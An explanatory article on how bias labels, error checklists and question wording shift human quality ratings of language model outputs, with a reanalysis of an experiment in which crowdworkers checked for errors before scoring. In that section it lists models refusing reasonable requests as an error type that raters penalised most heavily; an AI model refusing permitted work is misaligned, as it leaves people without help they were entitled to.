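# How bias labels and rating instructions change human quality ratings of language model outputs

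## How people rate model outputs and what they are told first

In human evaluation of language models, people called annotators or raters read what a model has written and judge how good it is. Most are paid crowdworkers or specialists such as translators, though some public websites collect votes from any visitor. Developers use the judgements to rank models and to train new ones. A rating depends on the text, but it can also depend on what the annotator read before scoring, such as a statement that the text is biased, a note about who wrote it, a list of faults to look for, or the wording of the question.

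In an invented example, a chatbot summarises a news article about rent control. The summary is fluent, but one of its figures is wrong. Annotators are randomly assigned to three groups, and each annotator gives the summary a single overall quality score from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). The first group sees only the article and the summary. The second group also sees a note that reads "This text is biased." The third group completes a checklist before scoring, marking whether the summary contains factual errors, repetition or irrelevant material. The average scores are 3.9, 3.4 and 3.5, respectively.

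All the groups rated the same summary, so apart from chance, the differences in their scores must come from what the annotators read or did beforehand. The half-point gap between the first two groups is the label effect, the difference in ratings of the same text caused by the label alone. The 0.4-point gap between the first group and the checklist group is criteria priming, a change in overall scores caused by having annotators consider a list of criteria first. Both gaps are mean shifts, or changes in the average score.

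A checklist can also change which response annotators rate higher without changing the average rating. Suppose a second summary has all its figures right but repeats itself. Annotators without a checklist might give the inaccurate summary a 4 and the repetitive one a 3, while annotators who have just checked the figures might reverse those scores. The average is 3.5 either way. This change in how much each aspect of a response counts towards the overall score is called reweighting, and it can happen with or without a mean shift.

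### Scores, preferences and criteria

The scores in the example are absolute, meaning that each response gets its own number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a typical five-point scale, on which a 5 means "correct, clear, and notably helpful" and a 1 means incorrect or unhelpful. Evaluators compare models by averaging their scores. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) used this method with professional translators, who marked the errors in English-to-Japanese translations and then scored each translation from 0 to 100%. The translations came from nine systems and one human professional.

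The level of such an average is not fixed. When annotators saw two translations at once instead of one, the average for each of the ten sources rose by between 5 and 11 points. The human translation ranked fifth when annotators saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three. Different annotators scored the same document in the different layouts, so some of these changes may reflect who was scoring. Individual annotators are also inconsistent. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites research on recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed their rating of an item when they rated it again after a short interval. Ratings in the middle of the scale were the least consistent.

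In a pairwise comparison, the annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, sometimes also recording how much better it is. The annotator doesn't have to decide what a score of 4 means. Public voting sites work this way. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), a test of coding agents, a participant plays two browser games that different systems built for the same task and votes for one. The order is random, and the site hides the systems' identities until it has stored the vote. This is an example of blind rating, in which the annotator judges without information about the source, the label or the experimental condition.

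To turn votes into a ranking, evaluators commonly fit a Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each system *a* a strength β_a and sets the chance that *a* beats *b* at

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_a − β_b)).

LMArena, a public leaderboard for chatbots, uses this model. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) criticises this because giving each system a single strength assumes an average voter, when groups of voters may want quite different things. Leaderboards usually rescale the strengths so that a gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of about 10 to 1 in favour of the stronger system (*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, 2026).

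Under this formula, a label changes the expected vote only if it changes the difference β_a − β_b. If both responses carry the same label and it lowers both strengths equally, the difference and the expected vote stay the same. If only one response carries the label, the difference shifts by the full penalty. On the 400-point scale, a label that lowered a system's rating by 100 points would cut its share of wins against an otherwise equal opponent from 50% to about 36%.

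Neither absolute ratings nor preferences are clearly better. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) note that people are poor at absolute judgements, but that each preference question yields less information and preferences can be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A). The choice of method can also change the ranking. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues had people judge the same eight texts from four models using four rating methods. GPT-4 came first and Mistral-7B last under every method, but the order of the middle two varied. Only five people used each method, so that difference could easily be noise.

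Criterion ratings are judgements on one named aspect, such as factual accuracy or repetition. They can be yes-or-no answers or scores on a scale, and an evaluator can combine them into a total using weights fixed in advance. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics, a scheme for translation, experts classify every error, and a common formula subtracts 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor one. When annotators give an overall quality score instead, each decides privately how much each aspect counts, so a label or a checklist could change those weights.

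### From ratings to training

Human judgements also shape the models, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the standard procedure, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Position*, annotators compare pairs of responses or rate single ones. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the annotators' preferences, then adjusts the language model so that its responses receive a high predicted reward. Most developers train on comparisons, according to Lambert, but developers can also use absolute scores by pairing the highest-rated response to a prompt with a lower-rated one.

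A mean shift and a reweighting affect training differently. If a note lowered every score by half a point, the same response would still score higher in each pair, and the reward model would learn the same preferences. A checklist that changed how much weight raters give each quality would reverse the preference in some pairs. In the rent-control example, ratings from annotators without a checklist would train the model to favour the fluent summary with the wrong figure.

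AI-generated judgements have replaced part of this work, but Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. He puts the price of a fairly small data contract at around $500,000. The instructions that come with such a contract therefore affect much more than a single evaluation.

### What annotators learn before they score

A bias label tells readers that a text or its source is biased, leans a certain way, or is unbiased, so it makes a claim about what the annotator is going to judge. An authorship label states only that a person or an AI system wrote the text, and readers draw their own conclusions about quality. In the experiment reported in *The impact of text topic and assumed human vs. AI authorship*, participants read one of two randomly assigned notices above each text. One said "The following text was written by a human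 author", and the other named ChatGPT and explained in a sentence what it was.

A list of criteria directs raters' attention without making a claim about the particular text. In Error Span Annotation, a method for judging translations, annotators first mark every major and minor error and then give a score from 0 to 100. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), who devised the method, write in *Error Span Annotation* that marking errors primes annotators. They regard this as an advantage because annotators can see the errors when they choose a score. Their method ordered pairs of translation systems the same way as a high-quality expert evaluation 94.9% of the time, and did better than scores given directly. But the direct scores came from an earlier campaign with other annotators, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of marking errors first. It does show that criteria priming is not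 necessarily a fault, depending on whether the evaluator wants a considered verdict on listed errors or the reaction of an ordinary user.

The wording of the question can affect ratings even without a label or list. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another, and actionable to a third. An evaluator who replaces "How helpful is this response?" with "How good is this response?" may get different scores because annotators are answering a different question.

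Psychologists have names for several ways in which such information can alter a judgement:

- Priming occurs when an earlier task or piece of information brings certain considerations to mind and so affects a later judgement. Criteria priming is the form that concerns checklists.
- A framing effect is a change in judgement caused by how a question or text is presented, with the substance unchanged. People choose differently, for example, when they read of a 90% survival rate than when they read of a 10% mortality rate.
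- Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first piece of information received. The crowdworkers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) leaned towards the labels that a language model had suggested to them.
- The halo effect is the tendency of a general impression to colour judgements of separate aspects. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to the psychologist Edward Thorndike in 1920.
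- A demand effect is a change in answers because participants guess what the study expects. A participant who reads "This text is biased" directly above a rating scale does not have to guess very hard.

The halo effect is a particular worry for criterion ratings, which depend on annotators judging each aspect separately. Elangovan and colleagues argue that annotators can mistake fluency for truth, and found that 9 of 19 papers they sampled from leading medical journals used rating scales to assess factual correctness or completeness. The five effects also overlap. A lower score under a bias label might come from anchoring on the note, from a bad general impression, or from a wish to give the answer the researchers seemed to want, and researchers cannot distinguish these causes from the average score.

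### Two meanings of "bias"

"Bias" can also refer to a property of the text, such as political slant or prejudice against a group. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) measures slant by asking people on both sides of an issue whether they approve of an AI system's answer. It found that the default answers of every model tested except Grok got more approval, on average, from liberals than from conservatives. *CoBia* (2025) measures prejudice more directly by asking annotators to mark each output 1 if it is biased and 0 if it is not. These marks are criterion ratings rather than bias labels in the sense used above, because annotators produce them and nobody shows them to a reader beforehand.

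Bias can also mean a systematic error in the rating. *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (2026), a study of peer review, defines bias as a "systematic and unfair deviation from impartial judgment". An annotator can be biased in this sense when rating a neutral text.

A bias label asserts that a text is biased, and it may also bias the rating. A label's effect on scores is not necessarily an error, though. If the rent-control summary did leave out one side's arguments, the note would be true and useful, and annotators who lowered their scores after reading it might be correcting an oversight, whereas the same drop would be a mistake if the summary were balanced. Researchers can measure how far the label moves scores by assigning it at random, but they need separate evidence about the text to decide whether the scores moved in the right direction. The terminology can also be confusing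 because *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) calls two of its own sets of scores "biased" and "unbiased", although its annotators never saw those words as labels.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would take a fixed set of model outputs, randomly tell annotators that each output is biased, that it is unbiased, or nothing, and collect overall quality scores. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test. The available evidence comes from experiments that differ from this design in one or more ways.

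The closest evidence comes from *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), in which people who received a strong warning that the model was politically biased rated it 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive (95% interval 0.21 to 0.42). However, participants rated persuasiveness rather than quality, and they rated a conversation they had just had rather than a fixed text that everyone read.

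*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) compares ratings of texts with no source label, a true label and a false label. The false labels shifted ratings the most. The labels named ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude as the source, and the same three models did all the rating, with no human raters.

People may well react less than models do to statements added to an answer. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) added short markers, such as appeals to authority or majority opinion, to otherwise identical answers. The AI judge lowered its scores by 0.57 to 1.56 points, depending on the marker. Human raters' scores for factual accuracy, logic, completeness and overall quality changed by no more than 0.30 points, a difference small enough to meet the study's statistical test for equivalence. Added statements therefore may not always change human scores, although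 none of these markers told raters that the answer was biased.

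## Why a label or an instruction could change a score

An overall quality score compresses several judgements into one number, so a label or a checklist can change it in several ways. In a simple model, an annotator perceives a response as having a level x_k of each aspect k, such as fluency or accuracy, and gives that aspect a weight w_k. The score is

S = b + Σ w_k x_k + ℓ + e.

The baseline b reflects how generous the annotator is, the sum runs over all the aspects, ℓ is a label shift that does not depend on the response's content, and e is random noise. Without a label, ℓ is zero. Annotators don't consciously do this arithmetic, and the model leaves out complications such as the scale's upper and lower limits. But researchers can fit it to ratings and use it to separate changes that look the same in an average.

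A note reading "This text is biased" might lower every score an annotator gives by half a point, which would change ℓ from 0 to −0.5. A note or a checklist might instead change the weights, so that accuracy counts for more and fluency for less. It might also change what the annotator perceives. Someone who has to tick a box for factual errors may check a figure they would otherwise have skimmed and find a real error, while someone who expects bias may misread a neutral sentence as slanted. In both cases, an x_k falls.

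### How new weights can reverse a ranking

Suppose one response is fluent but wrong and another is plain but correct. Annotators perceive the levels of fluency and accuracy below, on a scale from 1 to 5. This example sets the baseline, the label shift and the noise to zero to keep the arithmetic short.

| Response | Fluency | Accuracy | Score with weights 0.6 (fluency) and 0.4 (accuracy) | Score with weights 0.4 (fluency) and 0.6 (accuracy) |
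|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent but wrong | 5 | 2 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Plain but correct | 2 | 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

With the first pair of weights, the fluent response scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8, which is higher than the correct response's score. If a checklist led raters to shift 0.2 of the weight from fluency to accuracy, the correct response would score higher by the same margin.

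The average stays at 3.5 only because these two responses are, taken together, as accurate as they are fluent. In general, moving an amount of weight δ from fluency to accuracy changes the average score by

δ × (average accuracy − average fluency).

Language models often write fluently even when they are wrong. If a set of responses had an average fluency of 4.5 and an average accuracy of 3, the same checklist would lower the average score by 0.3 points. An evaluator who looked only at averages could mistake this drop for a label shift or for annotators becoming stricter overall.

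A change in perception affects the scores differently. If annotators had at first overlooked the error in the fluent response and perceived its accuracy as 4, they would have scored it 4.6 under the first pair of weights. Checking the facts would lower its score to 3.8, while the correct response would still score 3.2.

Criterion ratings can help distinguish these cases. If perception has changed, the accuracy rating of the fluent response should fall. If the weights have changed, the criterion ratings should stay the same but predict the overall score differently. A pure label shift should lower every overall score equally without changing the criterion ratings or their weights.

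Asking annotators how much each aspect matters to them may not reveal the weights they actually use. *Individual Importance Weighting of Domain Satisfaction Ratings does Not Increase Validity* found a similar problem in research on life satisfaction. People rated their satisfaction with 10 areas of life and the importance of each, but weighting the satisfaction ratings by stated importance did not make them a more valid measure. It is probably safer to estimate the weights from the annotators' scores.

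### Asking about a part before the whole

The usual explanation for a change in weights is accessibility, or how easily a piece of information comes to mind. People rarely recall everything relevant before they judge. They stop when they have enough to decide, so whatever they thought about most recently counts for more. An annotator who has just checked for factual errors should therefore give more weight to accuracy and less to aspects missing from the checklist. Accessibility alone does not predict whether the average score will rise or fall, because that depends on how well the responses do on the aspects that come to mind.

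Survey researchers have tested this idea with questions about life satisfaction, which also ask people to sum up many aspects in one answer. Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1988), in *Priming and communication*, studied how a question about dating affected 360 undergraduates' answers to a question about their lives as a whole. When the dating question simply came first, the students' answers about their lives were more like their answers about dating.

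Schwarz, Strack and Mai (1991) found a similar pattern when they asked 100 people how satisfied they were with their relationship and with their life as a whole. The two answers had a correlation of .67 when the relationship question came first and .32 when it came second. Relationship satisfaction could therefore account for 45% of the variation in life satisfaction in the first order and 10% in the second (the squares of the correlations). The correlation can change without any change in the average answer, so the result looks like reweighting.

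Schwarz and Strack (1999) argued from such results that reports of well-being depend heavily on the preceding questions and other details of the questionnaire. They also noted that when researchers asked the same people the same question twice within an hour, the answers correlated at no more than .60. In terms of the model, the noise e was large even without a change in question order.

A later meta-analysis by Schimmack and Oishi (2005) found that other research teams had obtained much weaker order effects, many of them not statistically reliable. Schimmack later reanalysed the data in Replication Index's *Thinking Too Fast About Life-Satisfaction Judgments*. The less precise studies tended to report larger effects, a common sign that researchers have left weak results unpublished. Correcting for this brought the estimated effect close to zero (p = .088), and the results from Strack and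 Schwarz's own studies were clear outliers. Schimmack is a party to the dispute, but a much larger experiment by other researchers also points to a weak effect.

That experiment was part of *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), a project in which many laboratories repeated 28 psychological studies. The experiment found a small difference in the opposite direction to the original. In the 1991 study, the two questions came first, so the project also included a separate analysis of participants who answered them before any other task.

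| Sample | Participants | Correlation, relationship question first | Correlation, life question first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarz, Strack and Mai (1991) | 100 | .67 | .32 |
| *Many Labs 2*, everyone | 7,460 | .38 | .44 |
| *Many Labs 2*, these questions before other tasks | 470 | .41 | .41 |

The confidence interval from the smaller replication sample includes modest effects in either direction but excludes an effect as large as the original.

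Question order may matter more for some respondents than for others. In *Life Satisfaction Judgments and Item-Order Effects Across Cultures*, Saeki, Oishi and colleagues compared Japanese and American participants who rated particular areas of their lives either before or after rating their lives as a whole. The Americans gave more weight than the Japanese to the areas that were going best, especially when they had rated the areas first. A checklist could likewise affect annotators from different countries differently.

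These results weaken the case that a checklist changes scores merely by bringing an aspect to mind. But people usually know how their relationship is going before they answer a survey about it, whereas an annotator may not know that a summary contains a wrong figure until a checklist prompts them to look. Finding the error can then lower how accurate they think the summary is, even if being reminded of accuracy has no effect by itself. Question order could matter for the same reason when people judge whether a news article is biased.

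### The replication dispute over priming

Question order is one part of a wider dispute about priming. Early priming research found, for example, that people recognise "nurse" as a word faster after seeing "doctor" than after seeing "airplane". Social psychologists then extended the idea to judgements and behaviour. *On the psychology of environmental preferences* describes priming as an effect of context that works "subtly and unobtrusively". Several well-known findings of priming effects on judgements and behaviour have failed to replicate.

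In the best-known study of behavioral priming, Bargh, Chen and Burrows (1996) had participants unscramble sentences. Participants whose sentences contained words related to old age walked more slowly down a hallway afterwards. Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated the study with 120 students, timing them with hidden infrared sensors instead of the original stopwatch. Students who had seen the old-age words took 6.27 seconds to walk down the hallway and the others took 6.39 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

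In a second experiment with 50 students, Doyen and colleagues told half of the ten experimenters that the old-age words would slow people down and the other half that the words would speed people up. The experimenters also knew which students had seen the words. When experimenters expected slow walking, the sensors recorded an average of 6.95 seconds for students who had seen the words and 6.52 seconds for the rest. When experimenters expected fast walking, the averages were 6.07 and 6.01 seconds. Yet the experimenters who expected fast walking recorded shorter times on their stopwatches for students who had seen the words, even though the sensors showed almost no difference.

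Other failed replications involve judgements, so they are more relevant to annotation. Srull and Wyer reported in 1979 that people who had seen words related to hostility rated a man in a short description differently. The *Registered Replication Report on Srull* (2018) repeated the study in many laboratories and concluded that current methods do not produce an effect large enough to detect routinely. *Many Labs 2* tested whether words related to heat made people more concerned about global warming than words related to cold. Among 4,204 participants, average concern on a four-point scale was 2.47 after the heat words and 2.50 after the cold words.

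An earlier project by Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, suggests that the problem does not extend to every effect of context or presentation. They tested 13 effects in 36 samples with a total of 6,344 participants, and ten of the effects replicated consistently. Two of the other three were priming effects, in which exposure to a flag or to money was supposed to change political or social attitudes.

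Unlike these primes, a bias label is visible to annotators, concerns the text they are about to judge, and gives them a possible reason to change the score. A walker has no comparable reason to slow down after reading the word "grey". A checklist is just as visible as a label and concerns the response. The failure to replicate the walking study is therefore weak evidence about labels or checklists. The failure to replicate the life-satisfaction study is stronger evidence, because its questions were also explicit and relevant to the judgement.

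Noticing a label or instruction could also make its effect smaller or reverse it. Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993) studied people who were aware that an earlier task might influence their judgement. Such people can correct for the influence, and sometimes correct too far. An annotator who suspects that a label is unfair might likewise give the text a higher score than it would have received without the label.

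Schwarz and Bless (1992), in *Constructing reality and its alternatives*, proposed that people's judgements move towards a piece of information when they treat it as part of what they are judging, and away from it when they use it as a standard of comparison. A note saying that a response is biased should therefore lower its score if annotators treat the note as part of the response. A badly biased example in the instructions could raise the scores of ordinary responses by making them look balanced in comparison.

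### What raters think they are being asked

Raters also interpret instructions as they would remarks in a conversation. As the philosopher Paul Grice observed, people normally expect a speaker to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear. Bless, Strack and Schwarz, in *The Informative Functions of Research Procedures*, argue that participants bring the same expectations to research and use them to work out what a question or an instruction means. An annotator who sees "This text is biased" above a rating scale may reasonably assume that the statement is true and that the researchers included it because it should affect the score.

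By the same reasoning, a checklist can increase or reduce the weight annotators give to the aspects it lists. In conversation, people avoid repeating what they have just said. Strack, Martin and Schwarz found that students' general answers no longer shifted towards their dating answers when the two questions appeared as parts of one conversation, probably because students took the general question to be about the rest of their lives. An annotator who has just marked a factual error might likewise take "How good is this response overall?" to mean "apart from the error you have already reported", and so give accuracy less weight. Another might read the question as a request for a final verdict on the marked errors and give accuracy more weight.

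Raters can also take meaning from a scale's format. Schwarz (1993), in *Judgment in a Social Context*, applies this conversational reasoning to leading questions and to the numbers printed on rating scales. An evaluator who changes a scale and adds a checklist at the same time therefore cannot tell which change altered the scores.

A demand effect begins with a similar inference, but the annotator may go along with the label while privately thinking the text is fine. If annotators simply complied, their scores would move in the direction the label suggests by about the same amount for balanced and slanted texts, which is the pattern of a label shift ℓ. The effect should be larger when the purpose of the study is easy to guess, for instance when the same annotator sees some texts marked "biased" and others marked "unbiased".

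Telling annotators that a computer assigned the labels at random could help to separate the two explanations. An annotator who trusted the label should then ignore it, because a random label contains no information about the text, but one who wanted to please the researchers could still guess the hypothesis and comply. Doyen and colleagues' experimenters conveyed their expectations in person, but a written label can convey expectations without an experimenter in the room. An evaluator who finds that a label lowers every score equally has good reason to measure demand effects separately.

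### Warnings and counter-argument

A bias label is also a warning, and psychologists have studied how people respond to warnings that a message will try to persuade them. *Forewarned and Forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) pooled experiments in which the message argued against the participants' existing views. In 17 of these studies, researchers measured attitudes after the message and compared people who had been warned with people who had read it without a warning. The warned group ended up 0.38 standard deviations further from the message's position (95% interval 0.28 to 0.48). The size of the effect varied widely, and two of the largest effects came from experiments with only 20 and 40 people per group.

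The effect reversed when researchers measured attitudes after the warning but before the message. In 20 such studies, warned people moved 0.37 standard deviations towards the position they expected to hear. Wood and Quinn argue that people feel gullible when they expect to be persuaded, and agree in advance to avoid that feeling. The shift was large when the source was an expert (0.71) and absent when it was a peer (−0.04), although the studies with experts also tended to describe the message as highly persuasive. Annotators score a response after reading it, so the resistance found after the message is a better guide to how a label would affect their scores.

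People may resist because a warning prompts them to think of counter-arguments. If so, distracting them should weaken the resistance. In three experiments in Wood and Quinn's data, some participants did an unrelated task between the warning and the message. With the task, the warning's effect went from −1.50 (negative numbers mean resistance) to 0.56, from −1.57 to 0.12, and from −0.69 to 0.06. The experiments were small, but the pattern fits counter-argument better than an automatic dislike of being warned.

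Another explanation is reactance, the theory that people resist because they feel someone is threatening their freedom to think as they like. Warnings that mention an intention to persuade should then provoke the most resistance, but before the message they produced more agreement (0.42) than warnings that gave only the topic and position (0.22).

The warning also produced more resistance when the topic mattered more to participants, in five of the six experiments that varied this. In one of the five, by Petty and Cacioppo in 1979, the warning's effect was −1.32 for participants to whom the topic mattered and −0.17 for the rest. Wood and Quinn link this to the defence of existing attitudes, a form of motivated reasoning in which people weigh information in a way that protects what they already believe.

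These theories predict that a bias label will lower ratings most for responses that contradict the annotator's views on a subject the annotator cares about. Such an annotator has a reason to look for faults and may perceive the response as less accurate or less fair. An annotator who agrees with the response has less reason to do so and may even defend it against the label. The label's average effect could then be small even if its effects on opposing groups of annotators were large. Crowdworkers who quickly rate many texts on subjects that don't concern them might show little resistance.

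The comparison is limited because the researchers in these studies warned people about an attempt to persuade them, whereas a bias label is a claim about the text itself. They also measured attitudes towards a topic, and a person can reject an argument and still think it is well written. Even so, the resistance that Wood and Quinn found is similar in size to the 0.31 drop in persuasiveness ratings after warnings about a politically biased model.

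### When a general impression spreads

A label could also cause a halo effect by lowering an annotator's general impression of a response. In the model, this lowers several values of x_k at once, including those for aspects unrelated to the label. If perceived fluency and accuracy each fell by 0.3 points and their weights added up to 1, the overall score would fall by 0.3 points, just as it would with a label shift of −0.3.

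Ratings of unrelated aspects can help distinguish a halo effect from other causes. A claim of political bias is no reason to expect more spelling mistakes, so if annotators who see the claim also give lower marks for spelling, a halo effect is a likely explanation. If only the marks for balance fall, they may have looked more closely for missing arguments or accepted the label as information.

Research on life satisfaction suggests that judgments of the whole and judgments of its parts influence each other. Prati (2025), in *The Relationship Between Global and Domain‐Specific Evaluations of Life Satisfaction*, analysed a Swiss survey that followed 25,181 people. Overall life satisfaction predicted later satisfaction with health, income, relationships, free time and work, and each of these predicted later overall satisfaction. The survey measured changes in people's lives over time, so it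 offers only indirect evidence about how someone rates a text in a single sitting.

If the influence also runs both ways in annotation, no order of questions is neutral. Whichever annotators give first, the overall score or the criterion ratings, may affect the other.

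## The experiment in which annotators checked for errors before scoring

The best-known evidence of criteria priming in ratings of language model outputs comes from an experiment with two groups of crowdworkers. Hosking and colleagues asked one group to give each response only an overall quality score. The other group checked the same responses for ten kinds of error before scoring them. The second group's error marks were more closely related to its own scores than to the first group's, and the researchers concluded that checking for errors had primed the annotators. Priming may explain this result, but the comparison does not establish it, because the same people provided both the error marks and the second group's scores.

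Hosking and colleagues first posted the paper in September 2023 and published it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2024. The error rates below are for models available in 2023, which are now long out of date.

### Two tasks with the same responses

The prompts asked for product descriptions, answers to how-to questions and summaries of news articles. Four models answered them: MPT 30B, Falcon 40B, and a small and a large version of Cohere's Command. The researchers also included the reference texts that came with the datasets, such as professionally written summaries. This made 900 responses, 180 from each of the five sources.

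Annotators saw responses to the same prompt in pairs and judged each response separately. Each response appeared once with a response from each of the other four systems, so it received four judgements from each group. The researchers averaged the four quality scores. For each type of error, they took the majority answer and counted a tie as half an error.

The ten error types were harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, acting outside a chatbot's role (for example, by offering to make a phone call), repetition, refusal of a reasonable request, wrong formatting, irrelevant material, factual errors, inconsistency with the request, and self-contradiction. A factual error is a false statement about the world, whereas an inconsistency misrepresents something in the prompt, so a summary can be true but inconsistent with the article it summarizes.

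All the annotators were native English speakers on Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. The score-only group rated each response from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good) using "whatever criteria you think are important". The error-checking group read definitions of the error types, answered yes or no for each one, and then gave an overall score. Both groups were told to imagine, when scoring, that they had sent the prompt themselves.

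The tasks also differed in their instructions and pay. Only the error-checkers' instructions included advice to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. Error-checkers earned £0.60 per pair of responses, and the score-only group earned £0.30. Median pay was above £13 an hour in every task, which implies that a typical error-checker spent less than three minutes on a pair and a typical scorer less than a minute and a half. Three minutes is a short time to make 20 yes-or-no judgements, some of which require a web search.

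The researchers barred people from doing both tasks. This kept the score-only group from learning the checklist, but it also meant the two sets of scores came from different people. The paper does not report randomly assigning annotators to the tasks, so people who preferred a longer, better-paid task may have ended up in the error-checking group.

### The names "biased" and "unbiased"

In their appendix, Hosking and colleagues call the error-checkers' scores "biased" and the score-only group's scores "unbiased". They chose "unbiased" because the score-only group had not seen the error criteria, which might have influenced them. Neither word appears in the instructions to annotators, so the experiment tests the effect of a checklist, not of a bias label.

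The names also imply that the checklist distorted the scores, but the second group might have been more careful. The first group's scores were still open to other biases. The terms "score-only" and "error-checking" describe the two groups without implying that either one's scores were biased.

### Errors and overall scores

The researchers first used the error marks to predict the score-only group's scores. They fitted a Lasso regression, which estimates a weight for each type of error and sets the smallest weights to zero. Each weight is the expected drop in the overall score when that error is present. Refusals had by far the largest weight, while factual errors and inconsistencies had much smaller ones. Hosking (2024) reports in *Navigating biases in human feedback for AI training* that harmful content, bad grammar and acting outside a chatbot's role had weights of zero because the responses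 contained almost no such errors.

The researchers concluded from this that overall scores under-represent factual accuracy. Factual errors may have had little weight in the scores because annotators missed them, not because they were indifferent to accuracy. Factual errors are harder to spot than refusals, since a wrong figure can look correct. The error-checkers' agreement with one another, corrected for chance, was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors.

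To look for priming, the researchers then calculated how strongly each error type correlated with each group's scores. Almost every error type correlated more strongly with the scores of the annotators who had checked for errors. The researchers took this to confirm that checking for particular errors affects the overall score that follows, which would be expected if the checklist had led annotators to give those errors more weight.

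### What happened to the average scores

A correlation can get stronger without scores rising or falling overall, and the averages in the paper changed very little. Hosking and colleagues also collected both kinds of score in a follow-up experiment with 1,500 new responses, which replaced the reference texts with outputs from Meta's Llama 2 13B.

| System | First experiment, score only | First experiment, errors first | Follow-up, score only | Follow-up, errors first |
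|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B | 3.79 | 3.66 | 3.51 | 3.53 |
| MPT 30B | 3.76 | 3.77 | 3.39 | 3.50 |
| References | 3.62 | 3.50 | – | – |
| Command 52B | 3.59 | 3.51 | 3.72 | 3.75 |
| Command 6B | 3.49 | 3.52 | 3.51 | 3.57 |
| Llama 2 13B | – | – | 3.52 | 3.63 |
| Average | 3.65 | 3.59 | 3.53 | 3.60 |

The error-checkers' average was 0.06 points lower than the score-only group's in the first experiment and 0.07 points higher in the follow-up. If checking for errors made annotators stricter, their average should have been lower both times.

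Differences of this size could easily come from who happened to be in each group. If 50 people did each task and their personal averages had a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the gap between the groups' averages would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.08 points, even if the tasks were identical. The choice of annotators can matter much more than that. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from data on how people rate harmful content, mean ratings shifted by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

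In the first experiment, the two groups' scores ranked the systems differently. Falcon came first with the score-only group and MPT with the error-checkers, while the reference texts fell from third place to last. The paper states that the references received the lowest quality scores of the five systems, but this is true only of the error-checkers' scores, and only by 0.01 points. Command 6B came last with the score-only group. In the follow-up, the order was the same in both groups, except that two systems tied with the score-only group but not with the error-checkers.

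If the changes in the first experiment came from giving the listed errors more weight, the systems with the most errors should have lost the most points. The ten error rates add up to 14 errors per 100 responses for MPT, 24 for the references, 29 for Command 52B, 35 for Falcon and 37 for Command 6B. MPT had the fewest errors and kept its score, and Falcon had many and lost 0.13 points, which both fit this explanation. But Command 6B had the most errors and gained 0.03 points. This check is crude because it counts a refusal and a spelling mistake as equally serious, but it provides little evidence that the checklist caused the new ranking. Falcon and MPT were also only 0.03 points apart in the score-only group.

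### Why one person's judgements go together

The case for priming therefore rests on the correlations. Suppose two error-checkers read the rent-control summary with the wrong figure. The first knows the right figure, marks a factual error and gives the summary a 2. The second misses the mistake, marks no error and gives it a 4. Their error marks correlate perfectly with their scores, but they might have given the same scores without a checklist, since the first already knew the figure was wrong.

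Some annotators in the score-only group would also notice the error, and others would miss it. But the researchers compared that group's scores with marks made by other people, and whether one person notices an error is a poor guide to whether another does. The match would therefore be weaker even if the checklist had no effect on anyone.

A short calculation shows how large the difference can be. Let annotator *i* give response *j* a correctness rating C and a quality score S, where a higher C means fewer errors, so that the correlations come out positive:

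C_ij = c_j + u_ij

S_ij = s_j + v_ij

Here c_j and s_j are the averages that a very large number of annotators would give the response, and u_ij and v_ij are one annotator's departures from those averages. Both u_ij and v_ij are negative for a strict annotator, or for one who noticed a mistake that most people missed.

Researchers then average each rating over n annotators. If the same people give both ratings, the covariance of the two averages across responses is

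Cov(c, s) + Cov(u, v)/n.

If different people give the two ratings, and one person's departures are unrelated to another's, the second term is zero, which leaves only Cov(c, s). The variances of the averages are Var(c) + Var(u)/n and Var(s) + Var(v)/n in both cases. So if Cov(u, v) is positive, the correlation is higher when the same people give both ratings.

For example, let Var(c) and Var(s) be 0.5, Var(u) and Var(v) be 1, Cov(c, s) be 0.25 and Cov(u, v) be 0.5. With four annotators, each variance is 0.5 + 1/4 = 0.75. The correlation is 0.25/0.75 = 0.33 for different people and (0.25 + 0.125)/0.75 = 0.50 for the same people.

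| Annotators per response | Correlation, different people | Correlation, same people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

No annotator in this example is primed. Averaging over four annotators, as Hosking and colleagues did, cuts the shared term to a quarter, but the gap in the correlation only halves because averaging also removes noise from the variances. A majority vote on the errors changes the exact numbers, but the problem remains because the votes still come from the people who gave the scores.

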